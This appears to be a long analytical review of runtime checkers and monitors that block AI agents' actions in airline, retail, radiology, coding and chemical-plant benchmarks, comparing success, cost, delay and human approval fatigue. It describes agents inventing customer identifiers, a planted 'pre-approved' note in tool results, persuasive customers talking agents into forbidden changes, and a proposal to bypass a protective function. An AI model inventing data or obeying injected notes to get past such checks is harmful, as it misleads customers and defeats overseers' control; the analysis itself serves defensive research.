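The best-known study of what happens after a block is by Sah and colleagues, who call the extra conversation and computation that a checker causes the "verifier tax". They ran each airline and retail task in τ-bench three times with every combination of two models (GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B) and three designs, for a total of 2,970 runs.

The plain design has no checker. The other two add a planner and a checker, but only one includes the policy rules in the checker's prompt. The same model fills all the roles, and the checker examines every proposed action. The table shows the share of runs that succeeded, split into safe and unsafe successes.

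| Agent and tasks | Design | Success | Safe success | Unsafe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | Plain | 22.7% | 0.0% | 22.7% |
| | Checker without rules | 25.3% | 0.7% | 24.7% |
| | Checker with rules | 23.3% | 0.0% | 23.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | Plain | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.2% |
| | Checker without rules | 20.0% | 0.0% | 20.0% |
| | Checker with rules | 21.5% | 0.6% | 20.9% |
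| GLM-4-9B, airline | Plain | 28.7% | 0.7% | 28.0% |
| | Checker without rules | 26.0% | 5.3% | 20.7% |
| | Checker with rules | 25.3% | 4.7% | 20.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | Plain | 4.9% | 2.6% | 2.3% |
| | Checker without rules | 5.5% | 4.4% | 1.2% |
| | Checker with rules | 5.5% | 2.9% | 2.6% |

The checker intercepted up to 94.1% of rule-breaking proposals, but the safe success rate (SSR) never exceeded 5.3%. Dantas and colleagues call this contrast the most consequential finding in the 38 studies they reviewed and summarise it as "Enforcement reduces SSR".

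The table doesn't support that summary, because safe success was never lower with a checker than without one. Over both models and both sets of tasks, the plain design had about 10 safe successes in 990 runs, the checker without rules had 24, and the checker with rules had 19. The agents almost never succeeded safely even without a checker, so the study can show that these checkers failed to fix the problem, but not that they caused it.

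Adding the policy rules to the checker's prompt made no detectable difference to success or safe success. But the checker "without rules" already had some of the policy. Its prompt included an instruction to reject database changes made before the agent had confirmed the customer's identity. It also judged each action against the plan of a planner that had been given the whole policy. The comparison therefore measures the value of repeating the rules to a checker that already had some of them, which may be small even if the rules matter a lot.

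### How 94% interception fits with invented identifiers

In the study's breakdown of violations, 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs contained invented data, mostly customer or order identifiers. The text also gives 93.7% as a share of unsafe successes, but the results table explicitly lists it as a share of all runs. It seems odd that a checker could intercept 94.1% of violations in the same set of tasks and still leave a violation in almost every run.

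The two figures can't refer to the same violations. At 94.1% interception, the checker rejects about 16 violating calls for each one it lets through. For nine runs in ten to still contain a violation, it would have to reject more than 14 calls per run on average. Sah and colleagues counted 2,414 series of rejections in 1,980 runs with a checker, and over 95% of these series contained a single rejection, so the average was little more than one rejection per run.

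A possible explanation is that the checker's instructions require it to approve every call to a tool that searches for data, because the agent needs such tools to identify the customer. If the agent searches for a customer under a made-up name, the checker approves the call, but the program that later labels violations counts the made-up name as one.

In one retail run without a checker, a customer didn't want to give personal details, so the agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. Sah and colleagues report that the tool accepted the search and the run scored as a success. They don't explain why a search for an invented person found an account.

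Agents evidently often invented identifiers even without a checker. Nobody had blocked the agent in this example, and every success by GPT-OSS-20B in the plain design counted as unsafe. Dantas and colleagues write that agents invent identifiers to get around blocked paths, but this evidence counts against that common reading of the study.

As a simple remedy, Sah and colleagues propose a program that rejects any identifier not found in an earlier tool result. It would need an exception for details the customer has typed, because the first search in a retail conversation has to start from an email address or a name and postcode. Even with that exception, the program would reject "John Doe".

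### Repeated rejections

If the checker rejected three proposals in a row within a turn, the software ran the last one anyway, which could let violations through. Only 28 of the 1,980 runs with a checker reached this limit. Sah and colleagues recalculated the results with all 28 counted as failures, which removed the one success among them.

The checker gave the same reason for all three rejections in these runs. Sah and colleagues conclude, plausibly but without testing it, that five or ten attempts would help no more than three. They had set the agents to always choose the most likely next word, which encourages repetition. A different message from the checker, or some randomness in the agent's wording, might have broken the loop.

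The result gives an airline good reason not to run the third proposal. Running it gained one success in 28 runs, at the risk of carrying out an action the checker had rejected three times. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), the software instead permanently blocks the call at the limit and sends a person the full history with the checker's feedback. If an airline's agents got stuck as rarely as these did, about 14 conversations in 1,000 would go to a person.

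### How low is recovery?

Sah and colleagues define the recovery rate as the success rate among runs with at least one intervention. In the design with the policy rules, it was 20.9% on airline tasks and 17.4% on retail tasks for GPT-OSS-20B, and 23.9% and 6.1% for GLM-4-9B. They take this as evidence that agents can't find an allowed alternative after a rejection.

But these agents failed most tasks anyway. With this checker, GPT-OSS-20B succeeded in 23.3% of all its airline runs and 20.9% of those with an intervention. Across both designs with a checker, the success rate was 21.3% for runs with no rejection or tool error, 18.7% for runs with only rejections, and 7.7% for runs with both. Some of the 2.6-point gap between the first two groups may arise because harder tasks lead to more rejections.

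The study's lowest recovery rate, near zero, is for actions rejected on safety grounds in retail tasks. For GPT-OSS-20B, this figure is based on three rejections, none of which was followed by success. On airline tasks, the same model succeeded after 32% of 25 such rejections.

With a limit of 15 turns, GPT-OSS-20B succeeded on 20–21.5% of retail tasks in the main experiment but only 3.2% in a separate test of longer conversations. Sah and colleagues mention the random behaviour of the simulated customer, but chance is very unlikely to produce a gap that large, so the discrepancy remains unexplained.

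More capable agents seem to recover better after a block. For example, PolicyGuard's 95 blocks on airline action tasks did not reduce the number of tasks that GPT 5.4 solved reliably.

Dantas and colleagues found no independent replication of the study and rated the certainty of its main claim "Very Low". They cite two other benchmarks with a similar gap between completing tasks and completing them safely, but one measured agents with no blocking. No replication seems to have appeared since their search ended in August 2026.

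The closest later test is *LEANGUARD*, from November, which used other models, a newer benchmark and a checker written as code. Recovery was low there too, at less than 10% of rejected actions even when the agent received an explanation. This is partly a sign that the checker was right, because many of the blocked calls could never have become correct. Of 1,702 blocked calls, 313 broke an outright prohibition, so the right response was to refuse. Another 551 were invalid, nearly all because a telecom agent tried to operate the customer's phone itself when it should have told the customer what to do.

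### Does a better message help?

Explaining why an action was blocked reduces pointless repetition. In *LEANGUARD*, agents were blocked 983 times when rejections came without an explanation and 719 times when they came with one. The number of rejected actions that agents later completed properly rose from 34 to 48. The recovery rate would differ this much by chance about one time in fifty, so the benefit is probably real but small.

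Kang and colleagues compare PolicyGuard, which tailors its messages to the conversation, with ToolGuard, which returns a fixed error text. On action tasks, ToolGuard added 1.5 to 2.3 times as many turns to conversations as PolicyGuard did. They attribute the difference to agents retrying blindly after the fixed errors.

However, ToolGuard also blocked more calls with two of the three agents. The last two columns below divide the extra turns by the number of blocks on the same tasks.

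| Agent | Extra turns per run, ToolGuard | Extra turns per run, PolicyGuard | Extra turns per block, ToolGuard | Extra turns per block, PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 5.83 | 3.81 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.93 | 1.72 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.88 | 3.00 | 3.4 | 1.9 |

PolicyGuard's messages saved turns per block only with Gemini. With GPT 5.4 and Claude, conversations were shorter mainly because PolicyGuard blocked fewer calls. The two systems also block different calls, so even the per-block figures don't isolate the effect of the messages. A fairer test would keep PolicyGuard's verdicts and replace its messages with a fixed text.

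Another approach is to correct the call while the agent is writing it. Dantas and colleagues describe Agent-C, which steers the model towards an allowed call. With GPT-5, compliance rose from 83.7% to 100% and task success from 66.1% to 70.6%, so blocking does not have to lower task success if the system can supply an alternative.

*LEANGUARD* includes a program that searches for a small change to the arguments that would make a rejected call acceptable. For example, if an account has spent 60 of its 100 units and the agent tries to spend 70 more, the program can propose 40, provided the task allows a smaller amount. Of 252 saved rejections caused by argument values, it found an acceptable change for 88, typically in 2 milliseconds. Nobody has yet used it in live runs. An airline would also have to ask the customer again before changing a price or flight they had agreed to.

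### Model calls and fees

In the study by Sah and colleagues, the designs with a checker made 1.6 to 2.2 times as many model calls as the plain design and used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, the word fragments that providers charge for. Token use rose more than the number of calls because each call processes the conversation again, and the plans and verdicts make that conversation longer. For GPT-OSS-20B on airline tasks, the average run used 32,500 tokens with the plain design and about 90,000 with the full checker.

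This overstates the cost of checking only before state-changing calls, because the extra calls include the planner's and the checker examined every message and lookup. PolicyGuard's checker ran only 1.3 to 1.6 times per airline conversation and added much less to the cost. The table gives the average model cost per conversation, calculated from the totals that Kang and colleagues report for 200 runs.

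| Agent | No checker | PolicyGuard | ToolGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 5.4 cents | 6.5 cents | 5.8 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.5 cents | 25.1 cents | 29.4 cents |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.2 cents | 9.9 cents | 10.7 cents |

ToolGuard's checks are code, so running them takes no model calls. But ToolGuard still cost more than PolicyGuard with Claude and Gemini, because each needless block makes the agent write more messages and reread the conversation. Its checks also make an estimated seven to nine record lookups per executed action with these three agents.

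A checker that follows the whole conversation costs far more. *PolicyGuide* reports that its checker adds 40 cents per conversation in airline, 34 cents in retail and 56 cents in telecom to the agent's own cost. The airline figure is about 36 times what PolicyGuard added with the same model. The checker runs seven to twelve times per conversation and writes more than 2,000 tokens each time. Its output accounts for over two thirds of its cost, because most of its long prompt is the same at every call and is cheap to reuse.

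Whether the extra cost is worthwhile depends on the task. In telecom, PolicyGuide raised single-attempt success from 38.4% to 86.6%, at a little over a dollar per additional success. In retail, success rose only from 80.0% to 80.9%, so each additional success cost nearly $40, and the gain may not be real.

### Delay

Few researchers measure how long checks make customers wait. Dantas and colleagues found a reported delay for only one of six systems that check agents at runtime. In that system, checks written as code added a few milliseconds per rule. None of the 38 studies they reviewed reported how checking affected the time to finish a task.

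Kang and colleagues measured how much time PolicyGuard adds. The average airline conversation grew from 32 to 45 seconds with GPT 5.4, from 39 to 58 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 68 to 112 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, including the extra conversation after a block. A typical check that let the call through took 8, 11 and 19 seconds respectively, and the customer waits for it just after saying yes. With the smaller GPT 5.4-mini as the checker, this wait fell to 2.6 seconds, and the whole conversation took hardly longer than without a check.

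PolicyGuide made conversations more than five times as long. In retail, the average rose from 35 to 194 seconds. The simulated customer replies almost at once, so the ratio would be smaller with people, who take time to read and type, but their conversations would still be minutes longer.

### People who approve without reading

Having a person approve each action might avoid the checker's mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the main problem with this, which is that people stop paying attention to what they approve (approval fatigue). Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, but this figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are probably harmless.

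Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid software testers. During a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 13.6% of the testers refused, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

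The testers had nothing of their own at stake in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was making its own automated check the default. The comparison used only dangerous commands, so it provides little evidence about false blocks. Still, the gap is very large, and the decline over a session is consistent with fatigue.

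*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports about agents and files, and the user's review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of approval requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command without making its effect clear. For instance, `python3 setup.py` looks routine but can run any code in the file.

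People check some decisions more closely than others. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Plans may be easier to understand, or people may more often want something different from what a plan proposes.

After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve each action. The hardest cases then go to users, who approve nearly everything. An airline that sends stuck conversations to an employee should keep these handoffs rare. It should show the employee why the checker blocked the action and what the action would do, in plain words such as "cancels a ticket bought last week, with no insurance".

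## Do the gains hold when the agent is deceived, and in other kinds of work?

In most of the tests described so far, the customer may be confused or insistent but isn't trying to trick the agent, and the records are correct. In the few tests with planted lies, agents with a checker still did better than agents without one. Outside customer service, the results vary a lot. Checks removed about a third of serious errors in a radiology simulation and most of the harm in a coding test, but made little difference for three of four models running a simulated chemical plant.

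### When the customer lies

A checker that reads the same conversation as the agent can be deceived by the same lies. Suppose the customer with last week's basic economy ticket claims to have bought it this morning. If the agent accepts this and proposes the cancellation, a checker that also relies on the customer's claim will find the 24-hour condition met and allow the call, while one that accepts purchase dates only from the booking record will block it.

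In one of the τ²-Bench airline tasks, a customer gives a false time to get a forbidden cancellation. Reddy and colleagues ran this task with gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4.1. The agents handled it correctly in all 16 runs with their code checks, and in at most one of 16 without them. The cancellation check reads the record, so the customer's claims can't change its result.

This is only one task, and it suits a database check well because the database contains the fact the customer lies about. If a customer with insurance falsely claims to be ill, no record contradicts the claim. A database check can't catch that lie, and a language model probably can't either.

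Kang and colleagues tried three deceptions on the 24 airline refusal tasks, with GPT 5.4 as both agent and checker. In the first, the customer claims a supervisor has already approved the request. In the second, the customer claims to have completed the required steps earlier in the conversation. In the third, the customer behaves as usual, but the results of two lookup tools contain a planted note that the request is pre-approved. The table shows how many tasks the agent handled correctly in all four trials, with Pass^4 in brackets.

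| Deception | No checker | Policy only | Policy and checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 (0.750) | 22 (0.917) | 24 (1.000) |
| Claimed approval | 18 (0.750) | 21 (0.875) | 21 (0.875) |
| Claimed earlier steps | 17 (0.708) | 23 (0.958) | 23 (0.958) |
| Planted note | 16 (0.667) | 23 (0.958) | 22 (0.917) |

With the full checker, the agent stayed three to six tasks ahead of the agent alone. But these deceptions were fairly weak, lowering the score of the agent alone by two tasks at most. The claimed approval didn't lower that score at all, though it lowered the score of the agent with the full checker by three tasks. The checklist gave no advantage under any of the deceptions, although with 24 tasks a difference of one or two means little.

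Kang and colleagues credit the results on the first two deceptions to an instruction telling the checker to trust only tool results. Repeating the test without that instruction would show whether they are right. In the second deception, the checker can also detect the lie because the earlier steps are missing from the conversation.

The instruction can't help against the planted note, because the note arrives inside a tool result. The checker mostly resisted it anyway. State-changing calls reached the database in 11 of 96 runs without a checker and in 2 of 96 with one. In one of the two, the checker explicitly rejected the note but still let the call through. In the other, it misjudged the customer's eligibility, and its reasoning didn't mention the note. Kang and colleagues warn that this resistance may not extend to other notes. A builder could reduce the risk by giving the checker only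 the fields it needs from a lookup, such as the fare and purchase date, and leaving out free text.

*PolicyGuide* tested agents against more persuasive simulated customers from CRAFT, a system that Itay Nakash and colleagues published in 2025. These customers invent reasons why they qualify for a forbidden change and try to talk the agent into making it. GPT 5.4 attempted 20 such airline tasks four times each. The customer succeeded in 20.0% of runs with the agent alone, 12.5% with PolicyGuard and 8.7% with PolicyGuide.

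The attacks succeeded in 16 of 80 runs with no checker, 10 with the other checker and 7 with *PolicyGuide*, so the two checkers differ by only three runs. *PolicyGuide* prevented a little over half of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. It reports preventing 91.3% of the attacks, but that figure includes the 80% that failed with no checker. Like PolicyGuard, it accepts facts about eligibility only from tool results.

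### Opponents who adapt

All these tests use a fixed set of deceptions, while a real fraudster can change the story after a refusal and contact the airline again. If every conversation had an independent 8.7% chance of success, a fraudster who tried ten times would succeed at least once about 60% of the time. The real chance depends on the request, since some lies may never work and others may work nearly every time.

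Feedback may make this worse. If it includes the missing condition, the agent may repeat that condition to the customer, and a dishonest customer then knows what to claim next. This could matter for a reason such as illness, but not for a purchase date, which the checker reads from the record.

*PolicyGuide* lists adaptive threats among the things that need separate testing. A useful test would give an attacker a fixed number of attempts and let them revise their approach after seeing each refusal. It should also run honest customers' requests through the same checker to count how many are wrongly blocked.

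### Misleading documents in radiology

Records can mislead an agent even when nobody is lying. Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* in October 2026 with six agents, including the recent models Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol. The agents wrote summaries of a finding and who had been told about it, drafts for tumour boards (meetings where doctors plan cancer treatment), and updates on recommended follow-up scans.

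The researchers invented 48 cases. For 43 of them, they also made a version in which one outside document contained a plausible error, such as a transfer letter that named the wrong side for a collapsed lung. These errors contained no instructions to the agent. Each agent attempted all 91 versions in three set-ups, for a total of 1,638 runs:

- The first had only ordinary safeguards such as access permissions.
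- The second added 11 rules in code, which tested, for example, whether a cited report existed and was current.
- The third also had a language model, Gemma-4-31B, compare each entry with the source documents before the software saved it.

A run counted as a serious error if the agent recorded something false or unsupported that could immediately affect the patient's care.

| Set-up | Runs with a serious error | Change from permissions only (95% interval) |
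|---|---|---|
| Permissions only | 19.4% | |
| Rules | 16.7% | −2.8 points (−6.1 to 0.5) |
| Rules and language model | 13.2% | −6.2 points (−9.5 to −3.0) |

Together the two checks removed about a third of the serious errors. These are averages over the six agents from an exploratory analysis, and the effect was too small to establish for any single agent. The choice of agent mattered more than the checks. With permissions only, the rate ran from 7.3% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 to 27.1% for GLM-5.3. (A Claude model helped draft the cases, which may have favoured Claude.)

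One run shows a rule working well. GLM-5.3 was summarising a CT scan that showed an unexpected blood clot in the lungs, which nobody had yet reported to the treating doctors. According to the previous day's chest X-ray report, someone had phoned through a different finding. The agent copied that finding into the CT summary and marked it as communicated, so a reader might have thought the treating doctors already knew about the scan. A rule blocked the entry because the cited report belonged to another examination. The agent then removed the entry and asked for someone to report the clot in person.

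The checks were less effective against the misleading documents. With permissions only, 25.0% of the runs with such a document ended in a serious error, compared with 17.4% with both checks. The agents opened the document in 83% of these runs, whether or not an error followed. Of the seriously wrong statements, 58% cited it as their source, and a rule that requires a source can't prevent those errors.

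The instruction to trust only tool results wouldn't help either, since the misleading letter is itself a tool result. In development tests, the same language-model checker did much better against instructions hidden in documents, stopping 24 of 25 scripted actions that followed them. An order to skip the rules looks more out of place in a medical record than "left" written instead of "right".

A stronger checker didn't solve this. For two of the smaller agents, Eminovic and colleagues replaced Gemma with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Claude blocked about half as many actions as Gemma (135 against 240), but a similar share of its blocks was justified, and serious errors did not fall. The researchers suggest that the remaining errors rest on information that looks well supported, so a more capable checker accepts it too.

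Most blocks were unnecessary, 64% with the rules alone and 68% with both checks. Half of the unnecessary rule blocks came from a single default that rejected any claim about status that had no rule of its own. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made the fewest serious errors, and 31 of the 35 blocks it received from the rules were unnecessary. Task success didn't fall detectably, because the agents could revise each blocked action twice. But a serious error remained in the document in 41 of the 170 runs with at least one justified block, for example because the agent deleted only the part the checker had flagged.

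A builder can reduce false blocks by raising the confidence required to block an action, but the checker will then miss more bad actions. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) describes a simple way to do this for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Before each state-changing step, a model answers "yes" or "no" to whether the action should run now. The software blocks the action if the model's probability for "no" is above a threshold, which the builder sets using a separate set of examples. With a threshold of 30%, it would block an action when the probability of "no" is 35%, even though "yes" is more likely.

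### Commands with hidden effects

A coding agent's shell command may not do what its name suggests, unlike an airline's cancellation tool. The command `make clean` runs whatever the project's build file lists under "clean". Normally that deletes temporary files, but it could also delete the source code, and a checker that reads only the command can't tell which files will be deleted.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a checker that runs the command before judging it. Caper takes a snapshot of the agent's workspace, which has no network access, and records what the command does. A language model then reads a short report of the effects. Caper keeps the changes if the model approves them; otherwise it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

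Caper was tested on 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a project tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task also has a harmless version with the same request and command. The agent was GLM-5.3-Flash, and the checker was GPT-5.6 Luna.

| What the checker sees | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No checker | 71.6% | |
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
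| The same, plus predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus observed effects (Caper) | 7.8% | 1.0% |

This ablation is unusually clean because it changes only the evidence given to the checker model. Without the observed effects, the checker prevented harm by blocking nearly everything. Asking it to predict the effects prevented more harm but did not help it recognise the harmless twins. Showing it the actual effects nearly eliminated the false blocks.

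The checker did even better when it saw only the command and its observed effects, with 1.0% of dangerous tasks ending in harm and no twins blocked. In PolicyGuard, by contrast, hiding the conversation made every permitted change fail. The results differ because a deleted file shows up in the effects of a command, but a customer's consent appears only in the conversation.

Wu and colleagues designed these tasks so that reading the command wouldn't reveal the harm, which favors Caper. They also tested Caper on 682 coding tasks from the SABER benchmark, which is unrelated to Cuadron and colleagues' system of the same name. On those tasks, 19.7% ended in harm without a checker, 6.7% with Caper, and 14.8–18.8% with five systems that read only text. But the agent completed fewer tasks safely with Caper, 48.6% against 57.4%, because it more often declined or stopped to ask the user. Each system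 attempted each task only once, and neither benchmark included an opponent who designs a tool to look harmless during the trial run.

A trial run adds little delay for a coding agent. The whole check took about three seconds per command, and the sandbox added half a second when the command went ahead. A trial run works only if the software can undo the effects, so it can't cover a message already sent outside the company. It would also add little for the airline, where the effect of a cancellation is already clear and the question is whether the policy allows it.

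### A simulated chemical plant

In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) were mainly concerned with whether an action would work. They simulated a plant that turns isopropanol into acetone in a reactor and purifies it in a distillation column. When something breaks, the agent can change a target such as a temperature or a liquid level, alter the feed, start a standby pump, operate some auxiliary equipment or do nothing. Eleven automatic interlocks that the agent can't override protect the plant, so a bad action usually leads to a shutdown, which they call a plant stop.

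They created 20 scenarios, ten with a single fault and ten with two or three. Without an agent, the plant stopped in 18 of them. They then compared five ways of validating the agent's actions:

- **None.** The software tests only that the command is one the agent may issue and that its values are within range.
- **Judge.** A second call to the same language model decides whether the action suits the fault.
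- **Digital twin.** A copy of the simulation runs the action forward for 30 minutes.
- **Fixed rules.** A program tests whether the agent has cited real measurements, named the hazard, stayed within its authority and followed the operating procedure.
- **Rules and projection.** The action must pass the fixed rules and then a 30-minute simulation.

After a rejection, the agent could try up to three more times. The table shows the number of plant stops in 20 scenarios.

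| Agent | None | Judge | Digital twin | Fixed rules | Rules and projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

In the first row, the agent could make a new decision every five minutes while the fault lasted. In the other rows, it acted once per fault, and again only after a serious new alarm or another pump failure. The two versions also differ in how the system diagnosed faults and explained rejections, so the first row isn't directly comparable with the second.

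For GPT-5 nano, Qwen and Mistral in the second version, the agent without validation reduced the stops from 18 to 7, and adding validation changed that number by two at most. The summary of *OperAItor* reports that validated agents reduced stops to 5–8, which is true but makes validation sound more useful than it was. Each combination ran only once per scenario, so a difference of one or two stops could easily be chance.

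The largest effect was for Llama, the smallest model, whose stops fell from 13 to 7 with the fixed rules. Blocking bad actions can't explain all of this drop, because Llama without validation did nothing in the four scenarios where a single pump failed. With the rules, it started the standby pump within two and a half minutes. Vyas and Mercangöz suggest that the form the agent had to fill in and the feedback on rejected attempts steered the small model towards a usable command. The versions with rules also used a language model for planning, which may have helped. As with PolicyGuide, much of the benefit may come from guidance rather than from blocking actions.

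**Why the judge did badly.** Llama had more stops with the judge than without it, and so did GPT-5 nano when it made repeated decisions. With GPT-5 nano, the judge approved some actions that led to a shutdown and rejected others that could have helped. The judge has to predict how connected equipment will respond, whereas an airline's checker can compare a booking with a written rule.

In one scenario, a drum collecting liquid from the column leaked. Without validation, GPT-5 nano lowered the drum's target level, so the control system drew out even more liquid. The plant stopped after 23 minutes, compared with 46 when nobody intervened. Simulating the consequences on the digital twin led to a different choice, to reduce the feed and raise the temperature at the top of the column, which kept enough liquid in the drum until the leak ended. The twin was an exact copy of the simulated plant,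 including its hidden faults, which would not be possible with a real plant.

The digital twin usually rejected an action because the plant would have stopped or would not have returned to normal within 30 minutes. When GPT-5 nano made repeated decisions, the digital twin accepted the first proposal in only 3% of cases, yet the plant stopped just five times. When no proposal fully solved the problem, the software could run the best one that improved on doing nothing. An airline can't do the same with forbidden cancellations, because even the least serious one breaks the rules.

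The fixed rules mostly rejected faulty paperwork, such as missing procedure steps or evidence that wasn't in the plant's log. In a separate test, they blocked 12 of 20 deliberately improper proposals. Of those 12, four were attempts to bypass a protective function, six called for emergency measures without the required evidence, and two skipped procedure steps.

The condenser cools vapour at the top of the column back into liquid. In four scenarios, a fault cuts its effectiveness to 20%. Vapour then builds up and raises the pressure, while too little liquid reaches the drum below. Asking for more cooling water can't make up for this. Vyas and Mercangöz simulated the main permitted actions one at a time, including standby pumps, a different feed rate, emergency cooling and new temperature targets, and none kept the plant within its safety limits.

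No checker can help an agent when each available option fails on its own, although a combination of actions might have worked. The right response was to call for help or shut the plant down in a controlled way. Stopping still counts against the agent here, whereas correctly declining an airline refusal task counts as a success. Most combinations also failed in three scenarios with a leaking drum. This brings the number of very hard scenarios to seven, which is probably why that number appears so often in the table.

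Vyas and Mercangöz paused the simulated plant while the agent and the validator worked. With Qwen3 8B on their hardware, a decision using the fixed rules and the projection took 398 seconds on average. In the fastest single-fault scenario, the plant stops about seven minutes after the pump fails, so the verdict could come too late. With GPT-5 nano, a decision took 28 seconds with the fixed rules and 99 seconds with the projection added.

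### Evidence from live use

Nearly all of these results come from simulations. Anthropic tested the automated check in Claude Code on real actions that went beyond what the user had asked for, and it missed 17% of them, according to Wu and colleagues. When they ran the same software on the two sets of coding tasks described earlier, 14.8% of the SABER tasks and 62.7% of the tasks with hidden effects ended in harm. They used GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and GPT-5.6 Luna as the checker, so they weren't testing the product as Anthropic sells it. The three figures measure different things, but the gap between the two sets of tasks shows how much a checker's results depend on what the agent attempts.

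An airline could test a checker on its own customers by first running it silently, recording each verdict without blocking any calls. Staff could then label a random sample of the calls it would have blocked and the calls it would have allowed. This would measure misses and false blocks, but not how well the agent recovers from a rejection, because it never receives one. To measure recovery, the airline would have to turn on blocking for a random half of its conversations and compare their outcomes with those of the other half.
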